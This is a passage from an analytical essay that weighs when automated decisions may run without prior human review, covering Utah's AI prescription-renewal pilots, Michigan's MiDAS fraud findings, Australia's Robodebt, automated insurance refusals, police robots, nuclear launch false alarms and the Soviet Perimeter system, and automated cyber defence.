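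Results from the first five months were mixed. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They thought 31% of the cases the AI had passed to them did not need a doctor. Such caution makes the system somewhat less convenient, but the state reasonably preferred it in a new system.

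Later figures are harder to interpret. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarises data that journalists obtained on 2,317 requests from January to September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. Reviewers flagged safety concerns in 13 renewals where both doctors disagreed with the AI. That is more than 2% of the renewals the AI completed, if all 13 were among them, or about 0.6% of all requests. Doctronic has claimed 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events, and the state has asked ten volunteer clinicians to review its figures.

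Even if doctors always agreed with the AI, these renewals might not be safe. The 91% figure measures how often doctors would have renewed the drug based on the information the AI had collected. Nonalgorithmic quotes researchers in JAMA Internal Medicine who found no public evidence that the system can see a patient's laboratory results or a doctor's notes. Some drugs on the list, including one for heart failure, require blood tests for safe use. If a patient's kidneys are failing and neither the AI nor the reviewer knows it, both may approve the renewal. The reviewer is then in much the same position as an officer who sees only a red symbol marked "hostile".

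Reviewing decisions afterwards protects patients only if harm develops slowly. A doctor who finds a bad acne prescription a week later can tell the patient to stop taking the drug, but a review a week later is too late for a drug that can upset the heart's rhythm within hours. How long a review can safely wait depends on how soon a mistake becomes irreversible, just as a person's ability to veto an automated gun depends on how many seconds they have before it fires. The Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* raises a similar concern about drugs whose dose needs frequent adjustment and patients whose condition can change quickly.

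Utah asks for more evidence when the drugs are riskier. A third company, Legion, uses AI to renew psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, doctors review the AI's first 250 decisions before the prescriptions go out, and the next 1,000 afterwards. They must find more than 98% of the first group and more than 99% of the second acceptable. The AI must pass the patient to a person if it detects suicidal thoughts or signs of mania.

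These thresholds are stricter than the one for acne, but a single percentage treats all disagreements alike. Nine disagreements in 1,000 would meet the standard even if all nine were about suicidal patients. A better rule would set a separate limit for errors that could kill. Showing that such errors affect fewer than 1 patient in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases without such an error, far more than any of these pilots requires. For the most dangerous drugs, it is easier to have doctors keep prescribing them. Utah does this with isotretinoin, an acne pill that can cause severe birth defects and that Nolla's AI may not prescribe.

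The state's medical licensing board went further and asked in April for the renewal pilot to stop. It argued that renewing a prescription involves reassessing the patient, checking for side effects and adjusting the dose. The state answered that a doctor was still reviewing every recommendation. That was a good answer for the first stage, but it did not address the last one.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but said that the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. An outside team that tried to misuse the system had found possible weaknesses, although the office thought the safeguards greatly reduced the danger to ordinary users. The benefit could be considerable, since a patient who cannot get an appointment may run out of blood-pressure tablets.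 To measure it, the state would have to compare how many people miss doses with and without the service.

Responsibility is clearer for Nolla, the acne service, than for Doctronic. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from limiting its liability for medical harm in its terms of service. Doctronic carries malpractice insurance, but its terms cap damages and require individual arbitration, according to research in JAMA Internal Medicine. In both pilots, a licensed doctor's name is on every prescription. Once the AI issues prescriptions directly, that doctor will answer for decisions that nobody reviewed in advance, which is fair only if the doctor can also change the AI's rules or switch it off.

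### When the person at risk also benefits

A patient with an implanted defibrillator accepts some risk of an unnecessary shock in return for a better chance of surviving. The same person bears the risk and gets the benefit, and can decide whether the exchange is worthwhile. By contrast, an automatic gun that mistakes an airliner for a missile kills passengers to protect a ship's crew, though the passengers gained nothing from the gun and never agreed to the risk.

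Consent can therefore justify an error rate that would be intolerable if a government imposed it on strangers. It also leaves room for individual preference. One patient may reasonably wait three months for a doctor's appointment, while another may reasonably accept a small chance of a rash to get a cream today. A navy, however, has to choose one set of engagement criteria for every aircraft that passes.

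Consent means little if the patient does not know how often the machine is wrong. Nolla's first patients cannot know this, because the pilot is partly meant to find out. The company can honestly tell them only that the error rate is uncertain and that two doctors will check the result. Consent is also weaker when the alternative is no treatment, because someone who cannot afford a doctor may accept a risk that a richer patient would refuse.

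Some people exposed to these risks have not chosen them. A person in cardiac arrest cannot consent to a shock, so rescuers assume that almost anyone would want one. A fighter pilot benefits from Auto GCAS but has to fly the aircraft the Air Force provides. A passenger chooses to ride in a driverless taxi, but a nearby cyclist has not chosen to share the road with it, and could reasonably object if the car protected its passengers by putting cyclists in greater danger. Even an acne cream can affect people who don't use it, because overuse of antibiotics such as clindamycin helps resistant bacteria spread.

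## Automated decisions against people in welfare, health insurance and policing

Someone wrongly accused of fraud because of an automated government decision bears the harm of the mistake and, unlike a patient with a defibrillator, gets nothing in return for the risk. The government keeps any savings. An official could usually take a day or a week to read the file, so most such decisions fail the first of the six tests, that there is too little time for a person to decide. Michigan and Australia nevertheless took officials out of these decisions, and both later had to refund people.

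### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using software called MiDAS to find and punish benefit fraud. The agency was short of money. It owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, after unemployment in the state peaked at 15.3%, according to a University of Michigan explainer (2024).

*Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC and CSG Government*, from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how the software compared the wages employers had reported with what claimants had told the agency. If they differed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, with 10 days to answer online or 14 by post. If the claimant did not answer, it recorded that they had deliberately deceived the agency. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant had denied any intent to deceive.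 The software then demanded the money back with a penalty of two to four times the overpayment. If the claimant neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, it began seizing tax refunds, and the agency could then take wages.

MiDAS could detect a mismatch between two records, but it could not determine whether a claimant intended to deceive, which separates fraud from a mistake. It therefore failed the test of a measurable trigger. According to an earlier ruling by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, some questionnaires were never sent, and others went to online accounts that people had stopped using, because the software searched six years of old claims. The questionnaires did not explain why the agency suspected fraud.

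Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the system flagged 53,633 cases of fraud in less than two years, and that a state review of some of those cases found 93% of the fraud findings to be wrong. The 93% covers only the cases in that review, though people often apply it to all of them. The agency's completed review in 2017 overturned about 85% of roughly 40,000 findings that the computer had made alone, and 44% of roughly 23,000 in which staff had taken some part.

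Staff involvement may have prevented some errors, though the two groups of cases may also have differed in other ways. An error rate of 44% is still terrible. The court's account suggests it was this high because staff used the same decision rules as the software, so an employee who followed them would also find fraud whenever a questionnaire went unanswered.

A consulting firm, CSG, had advised the agency to let the software recommend decisions and have examiners review them. But examiners would have needed a manager's approval only if they disagreed with the software. CSG also wanted to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because the penalties seemed too harsh, though that reluctance may have been a useful safeguard.

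The agency switched off the automatic fraud findings in August 2015. In a settlement, the state agreed to suspend collection and review the old cases, and it later prohibited fraud findings based only on computer-identified mismatches. WKAR (2019) reported refunds of about $21 million and said the demands had forced some people into bankruptcy. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that claimants could seek damages from the state if they proved it had taken their property without due process. The state agreed to settle for $20 million later that year, about seven years after the case began.

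### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and was meant to recover overpaid benefits. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, it looked for overpayments as far back as 2010–11 and relied heavily on "income averaging". Benefits depended on what people earned each fortnight, but the tax office's income figures were annual. The scheme divided a person's annual income by the number of fortnights and treated the result as their income for each one.

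Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then studies on benefits for the other half and correctly reports earning nothing in that time. The annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the computer calculates an overpayment of A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. It produces a debt of A$5,850, although the student owes nothing.

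Averaging gives the right answer for someone whose pay never changes. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the method for the Commission, pointed out in The Conversation that constant pay is unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, and especially for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. Many people on benefits are in that position, so the method was least accurate for the people it was used on.

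Before Robodebt, officials generally treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate, and could ask an employer for payslips. Robodebt left recipients to find the payslips, sometimes several years old, and averaged their income if they did not. Without the manual work, the department could start about 20,000 cases a week, up from about 20,000 a year. The scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business.

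The Commission, quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, called Robodebt's removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm it did". It recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government and a body to monitor it. However, an official who only approved the averaged figures would have prevented very little of the harm. The officials' investigations were useful because they uncovered facts that the tax record did not contain.

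### Refusals of health cover

The evidence about automated health insurance refusals is weaker, because the main American lawsuits have not reached a verdict. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, filed in November 2023, families of elderly patients allege that the insurer used software called nH Predict to cut off payment for nursing care. The software estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital by comparing them with earlier patients. In the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the families say that they paid for a promised review of their claims and that UnitedHealth used nH Predict instead.

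UnitedHealth has said that the software guides care and that doctors make the coverage decisions. It also argues that federal Medicare law overrides the families' claims and that the families skipped a mandatory appeal process (*Joint Status Report*, 2025). The court ruled that some state claims could not proceed but that claims for breach of the insurance contract could (Midpage, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*, 2025). In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records on whether the company had designed the software to override doctors' judgment (Law360, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*). The court did not find in either ruling that UnitedHealth did what the families allege. The case was still in its preliminary stages in September 2026, when the company filed its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action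 Complaint* (2026).

The original complaint put nH Predict's error rate above 90%, because patients won more than 90% of their appeals. This figure is much less reliable than Michigan's. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the success rate of appeals is weak evidence of how many unchallenged refusals were wrong.

Several states have barred health insurers from leaving refusals of care to automated systems. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed clinician to make any decision to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. The clinician must consider the patient's own history, and the insurer may not rely only on group data. A Texas law that took effect in September 2025 bars automated systems from making such decisions, wholly or partly. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review refusals personally. These laws still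 let insurers approve care automatically, which is sensible because a mistaken approval costs the insurer money, while a mistaken refusal may leave a patient without treatment.

A doctor's signature alone provides little protection. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at another insurer, Cigna, had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account, saying the process concerned payment for simple tests patients had already received. If ProPublica's figures are right, the doctors could hardly have read the claims.

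### Police robots and automatic force

In the best-documented cases of police using armed robots, the robots were remotely controlled. In July 2016, a gunman killed five officers in Dallas before police cornered him in a college building. After hours of negotiation, police drove a bomb-disposal robot carrying explosives towards him, and an officer detonated them, killing him. The case raises questions about when police may kill, but the force was not automatic, because a person chose the target and authorised the killing. San Francisco's supervisors voted in November 2022 to let police use robots in a similar way, then reversed the decision a week later after protests.

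Remote control weakens the argument that police need robots to fire by themselves, because the operator is out of danger and can usually wait. Hostages or bystanders may still be in danger, and sometimes there is very little time to act. Even then, software would have to tell a gun from a phone and an attack from an attempt to surrender, so it would probably fail the test of a measurable trigger.

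Existing rules on police force assume that an officer decides whether to use it. The United Nations' 1990 principles on firearms allow police to kill intentionally only when strictly unavoidable to protect life, and normally require a warning first. American constitutional law generally allows deadly force against a fleeing suspect only if the officer has good reason to believe that the suspect poses a serious danger. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover police departments, and no equivalent federal review would apply if a city wanted to buy an automatic turret.

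*Katko v. Briney* (1971) is an old precedent for private guards and property owners. The Iowa Supreme Court upheld damages against a couple who had rigged a shotgun to fire when anyone opened a bedroom door in their empty farmhouse. The shotgun wounded a man who had come to steal old bottles. The court reasoned that owners may not use a device to inflict force that they could not lawfully use in person. A camera and image-recognition software would make the shotgun more selective, but the owners still could not lawfully shoot a burglar who threatened nobody.

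The evidence from borders is less clear. Reports disagree about whether the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun, could fire at people without approval. The Israeli army said that a turret it installed in Hebron in 2022 to fire stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets was remotely controlled. New software could in principle give either weapon an automatic mode, and people facing it would have no way of knowing.

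Recent proposals have mostly kept a person in control. In 2025 Florida funded a school trial of remotely piloted drones that can fire pepper balls at an attacker. A US law passed that December lets trained state and local police disable threatening drones, which is closer to a navy's defence against enemy equipment than to force against people. Human Rights Watch argued in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) that a treaty on autonomous weapons should also cover law enforcement, since most of the UN talks concern war.

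### What European and British law requires

The EU's main rule on automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must still be able to give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. A separate directive sets similar limits on automated decisions by police.

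An agency might try to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a bank had refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court did not specify how strongly, but an agency would have a weak defence if its official approved nearly every fraud score without reading the file.

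In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. In April 2026 the member states' negotiators restored that structure, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). But the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft from May 2026, would still loosen the exception for contracts by letting a company automate a decision even if a human could have made it.

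The member states agreed their position on 21 October, and that text may differ from the May draft. White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that negotiations on the final law can begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position. Until the new law passes, the original Article 22 applies.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, override their output and stop them. It does not require a person to approve each decision. These requirements were due to apply to systems used for public benefits and policing from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review.

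The AI Act might not have covered MiDAS or Robodebt, because its definition of AI is not meant to include software that only follows rules written by people. The federal judge in Michigan described MiDAS as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", and Robodebt's central calculation was a division. Article 22 of the GDPR covers rule-based software as well as AI, so it is the more useful protection against simple but very harmful systems.

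On 5 February 2026, Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act replaced the British version of Article 22 with a framework that Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes as more permissive and based on safeguards. An organisation may now automate most significant decisions if it tells the people affected, lets them respond and lets them obtain human review. Littler notes that the stricter limits still apply to decisions based even partly on special category data, which includes health records. The law might therefore allow an automated demand to repay a benefit but not an automated refusal of medical cover.

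The British rules on automated decisions do not apply if a person was meaningfully involved in the decision. Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* points out that ministers can define "meaningful" in later regulations. They could require the reviewer to have the evidence, time and authority to disagree, or they could set a much lower standard.

### Speed and consistency against the right to be heard

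Supporters of automation can point out that officials are slow, inconsistent and sometimes prejudiced. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), a study of American asylum cases, found that one judge in Miami granted asylum to 88% of Colombian applicants and another to 5%. Software would at least apply one standard to every applicant. Delay also harms people. A family waiting for its first unemployment payment may fall behind on the rent while an official works through a backlog.

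Avoiding delay is a good reason to automate payments, because the family gets its money sooner and the agency can correct a small overpayment later. It is a much weaker reason to automate accusations. For an old benefit debt, d in the expected-loss rule (the chance that waiting lets a real threat through) is close to zero, because the agency can usually still collect the money next month. Even a mediocre reviewer is then worth having unless the review costs more than the harm it prevents. Michigan demanded $19,910 from Grant Bauserman, who owed nothing. An hour of review by an official, at $100, would have cost about 0.5% of that demand.

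Consistency helps if the rule is right. Robodebt was consistent, so it repeated the same mistake hundreds of thousands of times. Less consistent human officials would probably have made some of those errors too, but some officials would have asked for payslips.

The argument about prejudice is stronger, because review beforehand by a biased official may be worse than no review. But software can reproduce old prejudices if it learns from past decisions. An agency can also reduce prejudice without removing officials, for example by hiding names from them and comparing their decisions on similar cases.

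An accused person also has a reason to be heard that does not depend on the system's error rate. The facts are often in dispute, and the accused may be the only one who knows why two records disagree. A hearing lets that person explain and makes an official give reasons. An automatic gun that shoots down missiles at sea is a poor precedent for an automatic accusation, partly because its target is not a person who could explain.

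The six tests give these results:

| Test | Michigan and Robodebt | Software that refuses care | Robot that shoots people by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little time for a person | No, the records were often years old | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Measurable trigger | Measured mismatches, not fraud or fortnightly income | A patient's need is only partly measurable | Not reliably |
| Bounds | Too weak to prevent mass errors | Depend on the insurer | Could limit place and range |
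| Ability to stop it | Mostly after the accusation | Mostly after the refusal | Only if an operator has time |
| Measured benefit | No, reviews found widespread errors | Not shown publicly | Not shown publicly |
| Answerable person | The state, after years of litigation | The insurer, though it may dispute who decided | Unsettled |

### Whether an appeal can replace prior review

Agencies often answer these objections by promising that anyone can appeal. A fast appeals process could cost less than reviewing every case, since officials would review only disputed decisions. Whether it protects people equally well depends on how many appeal, how often they succeed and how much harm occurs in the meantime.

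Suppose *a* is the share of wrongly accused people who appeal, *r* is the share of those appeals that succeed, and *w* is the share of the harm that is already permanent by then. Appeals prevent *a*·*r*·(1 − *w*) of the harm from wrongful decisions, while prior review prevents *s*, the share of errors that the reviewer catches. If 20% appeal, 90% of them win and 10% of the harm is permanent, appeals prevent about 16% of the harm. A reviewer who catches half of the errors prevents 50%, about three times as much. But if the agency telephones everyone it accuses and suspends collection, so that 70% appeal and only 5% of the harm is permanent, appeals prevent about 60% at the same success rate.

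Michigan's appeals were a poor substitute for human review beforehand because many people learned of the accusation after the deadline to appeal. Bauserman received the agency's notices in December 2014 and protested in time, but the agency still took his tax refund in June 2015 and did not withdraw the accusation until September. It could have avoided this by having someone read his protest before taking the refund.

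In Australia, successful appeals did not stop the errors from recurring. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that numerous tribunal decisions rejected income averaging while the Robodebt scheme continued. People who won their appeals escaped a debt, but the department kept using the method against everyone else. An appeal system for automated decisions therefore needs a rule that suspends the software after several similar appeals succeed.

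The complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal a refusal. At that rate, 10,000 refusals would produce 20 appeals, and if policyholders won 90% of them, 18 would succeed. Even if only a tenth of the refusals were wrong, at least 982 of those 1,000 would stand.

To decide whether the government must hold a hearing before acting against someone, American courts weigh the person's interest, the risk of error and the value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest. This test comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which the Supreme Court allowed the government to stop disability payments before a full hearing. Six years earlier, the Court had required a hearing before the government stopped welfare, because people who depend on welfare may have nothing to live on while they wait. Midpage's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), a summary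 of an appeals court ruling on MiDAS, lists *Mathews* among the precedents.

A prompt appeal can reasonably replace prior review for a modest debt if the notice reaches the person and the agency collects nothing until the appeal is over. Repayment with interest then covers most of the cost of a mistake. Repayment is not enough when the agency takes someone's only income, because a later refund cannot undo an eviction. The Robodebt commission heard from mothers whose children had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. The accusation itself harms some people, even if collection is suspended.

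Medicare has a fast appeal for patients whose insurer is about to stop paying for a nursing home, and an independent reviewer normally decides within a day or so of getting the records. This can work for a patient who has a relative to request the appeal. A confused patient who is alone may go home too early and fall, so a doctor should examine the case before the insurer stops paying. After a police robot fires on someone, an inquiry or a lawsuit can establish that it should not have fired, but cannot reverse the injury.

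## Nuclear launch and cyber operations

Michigan could have taken a week to read a protest before it seized a tax refund. A president facing a nuclear attack may have only minutes, and a computer worm can spread through a network while an analyst is reading the first alert. Nuclear launch and cyber operations share the time pressure of missile defence but differ from it in what the automatic action does and whether anyone can undo it.

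### The minutes available to a president

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the president, as the Congressional Research Service explains. A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast would take perhaps half as long. A policy called launch under attack allows the president to fire America's land-based missiles before the incoming warheads destroy them in their silos.

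Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, gives a timeline for an attack from Russia:

| Minutes after the Russian launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the heat of the rockets |
| 4 | Warning teams report how confident they are that the attack is real |
| 4 to 10 | Officers contact the president and explain the options |
| 10 to 17 | The president deliberates, while radars confirm the attack |
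| 17 to 22 | The order goes out and missile crews authenticate it |
| 22 to 27 | American land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27 to 30 | Russian warheads begin to explode |
| 35 to 40 | American submarines begin to fire |

This leaves the president about seven minutes. The Nuclear Threat Initiative estimates two or three minutes at best. The other steps before the first American launch take about 15 minutes, so a submarine-launched missile that arrived in 15 minutes would leave the president no time.

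A warship's interceptor destroys the incoming missile, but nuclear retaliation does not stop warheads already in flight. It might destroy weapons that Russia had held back, but its main purpose is to deter the attack. A president who misses the deadline may lose the missiles in the silos but still have the submarines. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* notes that striking back later with the remaining forces would give leaders more time and reduce the risk of responding to a false alarm. Supporters of keeping the option to launch before the warheads land reply that it strengthens deterrence and that no president has to use it.

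### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missiles, showed a massive Soviet attack. A simulated attack from a test had entered the live display. In *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), Defence Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that the display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles, but that the radars, which were working normally, detected none. Two other command posts received some sensor data directly, and officers there noticed discrepancies within a minute. A conference judged the alarm false in under six minutes. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off anyway, though the president was not on board, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

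On 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the US bombers, showed two incoming missiles and then, 18 seconds later, 200. A faulty chip was replacing zeros with twos in a routine message from NORAD. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, report that duty officers recognised the error within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. Bomber crews had started their engines but did not take off. The same fault caused another alarm three days later.

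On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five American launches and gave the warning its highest reliability rating. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had no confirmation from radar. He expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles, and he had reason to distrust a system that the Soviet Union had rushed into service. Petrov reported a false alarm, although he later put the odds at "50/50", according to Chatham House. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) suggests that sunlight reflecting off high clouds caused the false alarm.

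Petrov is often credited with preventing a nuclear war, but that probably overstates his role. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, says in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) that the alert went up the chain of command automatically and that Petrov could neither order a launch nor stop one. He also says Soviet leaders would have fired only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

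Engineers could turn much of the officers' reasoning into software. A rule that read the sensors directly and required both a satellite and a radar to detect the attack would have rejected all three alarms. A rule that ignored small attacks would have stopped only the 1983 alarm, since the American screens showed hundreds of missiles or more. But it is easy to choose the right rule in hindsight. The officers had to recognise faults that the designers had not anticipated.

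In *False Missile Alerts* (1980), Defense Secretary Harold Brown assured President Carter that "human safeguards" would catch every false alert. Podvig was less confident in these safeguards when he reconstructed the June 1980 alarms for *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2023). On 3 June, the emergency conference ended 32 minutes after the first false reading. Every command post had concluded that the data were wrong, but the duty officer then called in more senior people, and a command aircraft in the Pacific took off as a result. On 6 June, bomber crews started their engines again, even though NORAD was deliberately running the faulty configuration to find the error.

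The evidence partly supports both men. Nobody took an irreversible step, but officers kept following their procedures for an attack they did not believe was real. They might also have been harder to convince that the data were wrong if the two countries had been close to war.

Hart and Goldwater's figures also show how low the base rate of real attacks was. In the 18 months to June 1980, officers held 147 conferences about detections of possible threats to North America. Four led to a higher-level threat assessment, and none of the detections was an attack. Unlike a ship's captain, the officers cannot raise the base rate by choosing when to switch their system on, because it has to run every day.

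### What is known about Perimeter

Soviet leaders feared that an American strike would kill them before they could order retaliation. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, to make sure the order would still go out.

In the usual account, leaders would activate Perimeter during a crisis. It would then monitor for signs of nuclear explosions and check whether it could still reach the political and military leadership. Smith (2009), in *The Dead Hand*, lists sensors for heat, ground shock, sound, air pressure and radioactivity. If it detected explosions and the leaders did not respond, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch special rockets that would transmit launch orders to the nuclear missiles in their silos.

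The National Security Archive describes this arrangement as semi-automatic because the officers had to act. Smith reports that former Soviet officials raised the possibility of a fully automatic version in interviews, but some doubted that Perimeter was reliable or even fully deployed. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was still on duty. There is good evidence of Perimeter's existence and purpose, and reasonable evidence that it included a human step, but full automation remains unproven.

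The officers' approval may have been a weak safeguard. They would have been cut off from their leaders and might have known little except that the system's conditions were met.

### Deterrence and the error that nobody can repeat

The best argument for automatic retaliation is that it could make leaders less hasty. A leader who expects to lose the ability to respond has a reason to fire at the first warning, when a false alarm is hardest to rule out. If retaliation is certain, the leader can wait. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a Wired article in which two people familiar with Perimeter said it was meant to restrain the Soviet Union's own "hotheads". This would explain why the Soviet Union kept it secret, although a secret system cannot deter an enemy. Perimeter also waited for explosions, so sunlight on clouds could not trigger it.

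Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin made a related proposal for the United States in 2019. They argued that faster and stealthier missiles were leaving the president too little time to order a response, and that an automated system using AI might be needed to guarantee one.

Their argument is persuasive if the only alternative is to launch on early warning, but there are other options. British prime ministers write sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. A commander can spend days confirming this before opening the letter, and a person still carries out the instructions. A country without submarines that can survive a first strike has a harder choice.

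The main objection to automated nuclear launch is that a mistake could not be undone or averaged over many trials. Doctors can weigh an implanted defibrillator's unnecessary shocks against the lives it saves, but a single false launch could kill millions of people, and there might be no later successes to offset it. By the 3/n rule, showing that a system had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of launching by mistake would take 30,000 years of operation without an error. Even a chance of 1 in 1,000 per year adds up to about 5% over 50 years. Engineers can test for faults they know about, but after the 1980 alarms NORAD could not make the suspected chip fail again.

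Supporters of automation can answer that keeping a person in charge is also risky. If automation reduced the yearly chance of a deliberate attack by more than it increased the chance of an accidental one, it could make nuclear war less likely overall. The logic is sound, but nobody knows how large either change would be. When no attack comes, nobody can tell whether the system deterred the enemy or the enemy never intended to attack.

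Of the six tests, measured benefit most clearly separates nuclear retaliation from missile defence. A navy can fire an automatic gun at practice targets, count hits and false alarms, and estimate how many sailors the gun would save, but nobody can measure the benefit of automatic nuclear retaliation this way. Automatic retaliation also fails the test of whether people can stop it, because nobody can recall the missiles after launch.

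### Rules on AI and nuclear launch

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was useful because China had not said this jointly with the United States before, but it is not a treaty, has no means of verification, and does not include Russia. Britain, France and the United States had already committed in 2022 to keeping human control over both the decision and the actions critical to informing it.

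People remained in control throughout the 1980 alarms, but the information they received was wrong. An AI that misjudged satellite data could also mislead a president without making any decision itself, and its output might be harder to question than the random twos on the screens in 1980. The Pentagon is now replacing much of its nuclear command network, which some estimates put at 250 separate systems, according to the Congressional Research Service.

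There is fairly little American law on this. Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action. As a statement of policy, it is weaker than a ban.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's June 2026 draft would go further by prohibiting the use of autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association. Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The draft does not include the ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. It would clearly rule out a fully automatic Perimeter, but a version in which software assessed the attack and an officer approved its conclusion would be harder to classify.

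### Blocking an attack on one's own network

Automatic action is much easier to justify when a computer defends its own network, for example by blocking traffic from a suspicious address, suspending a user's account or disconnecting an infected machine. Waiting for human approval can give an attack time to spread. In the first minute of the Slammer worm's outbreak in 2003, the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds, fast enough for one infected machine to become about 130. An analyst who took five minutes to approve each disconnection would have been far too late.

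Mistaken blocks usually do little harm, because an administrator can reconnect a machine or unblock an address. The owner can also strictly limit which machines the software controls, test it on ordinary traffic and count how often it blocks something harmless. Automatic blocking can therefore pass all six tests.

The exceptions are networks that people's safety depends on. In April 2010, an update caused McAfee's antivirus software to mistake a core Windows file for a virus and quarantine it on thousands of computers. Many of them then restarted repeatedly, and some hospitals in Rhode Island turned away emergency patients without serious injuries. A hospital should probably let software disconnect an office laptop automatically but require a person's approval before it disconnects a ward's monitors.

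### Attacking someone else's computers

The first test is much harder to pass for an automatic counterattack on an attacker's computers than for blocking traffic, because once the defender has blocked the traffic, there is usually time to investigate. The trigger is also unreliable, because attackers often work through computers they have hijacked. A counterattack might disable a clinic's server in a third country while the attacker moves to another machine.

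In 2014 Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor, warned about MonsterMind, an alleged American programme that could strike back automatically against a cyberattack. His account remains unconfirmed. The evidence on how far a cyberattack can spread is better. In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a destructive program aimed at Ukraine. It spread by itself to companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk, and the White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion.

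The Department of Defense excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities" from Directive 3000.09, its rules for autonomous weapons. A program that could shut down a power station without human authorisation would therefore not need the senior review that an automatic turret might, even if the program endangered more people.

The law of war covers cyberattacks in an armed conflict, and military lawyers review cyber weapons for legality. Federal law requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 48 hours of a sensitive military cyber operation. A 2018 presidential memorandum, NSPM-13, reportedly allows the president to delegate approval of operations to the defence secretary, but its text is secret. The public rules do not require a person to approve each action in an automated attack.

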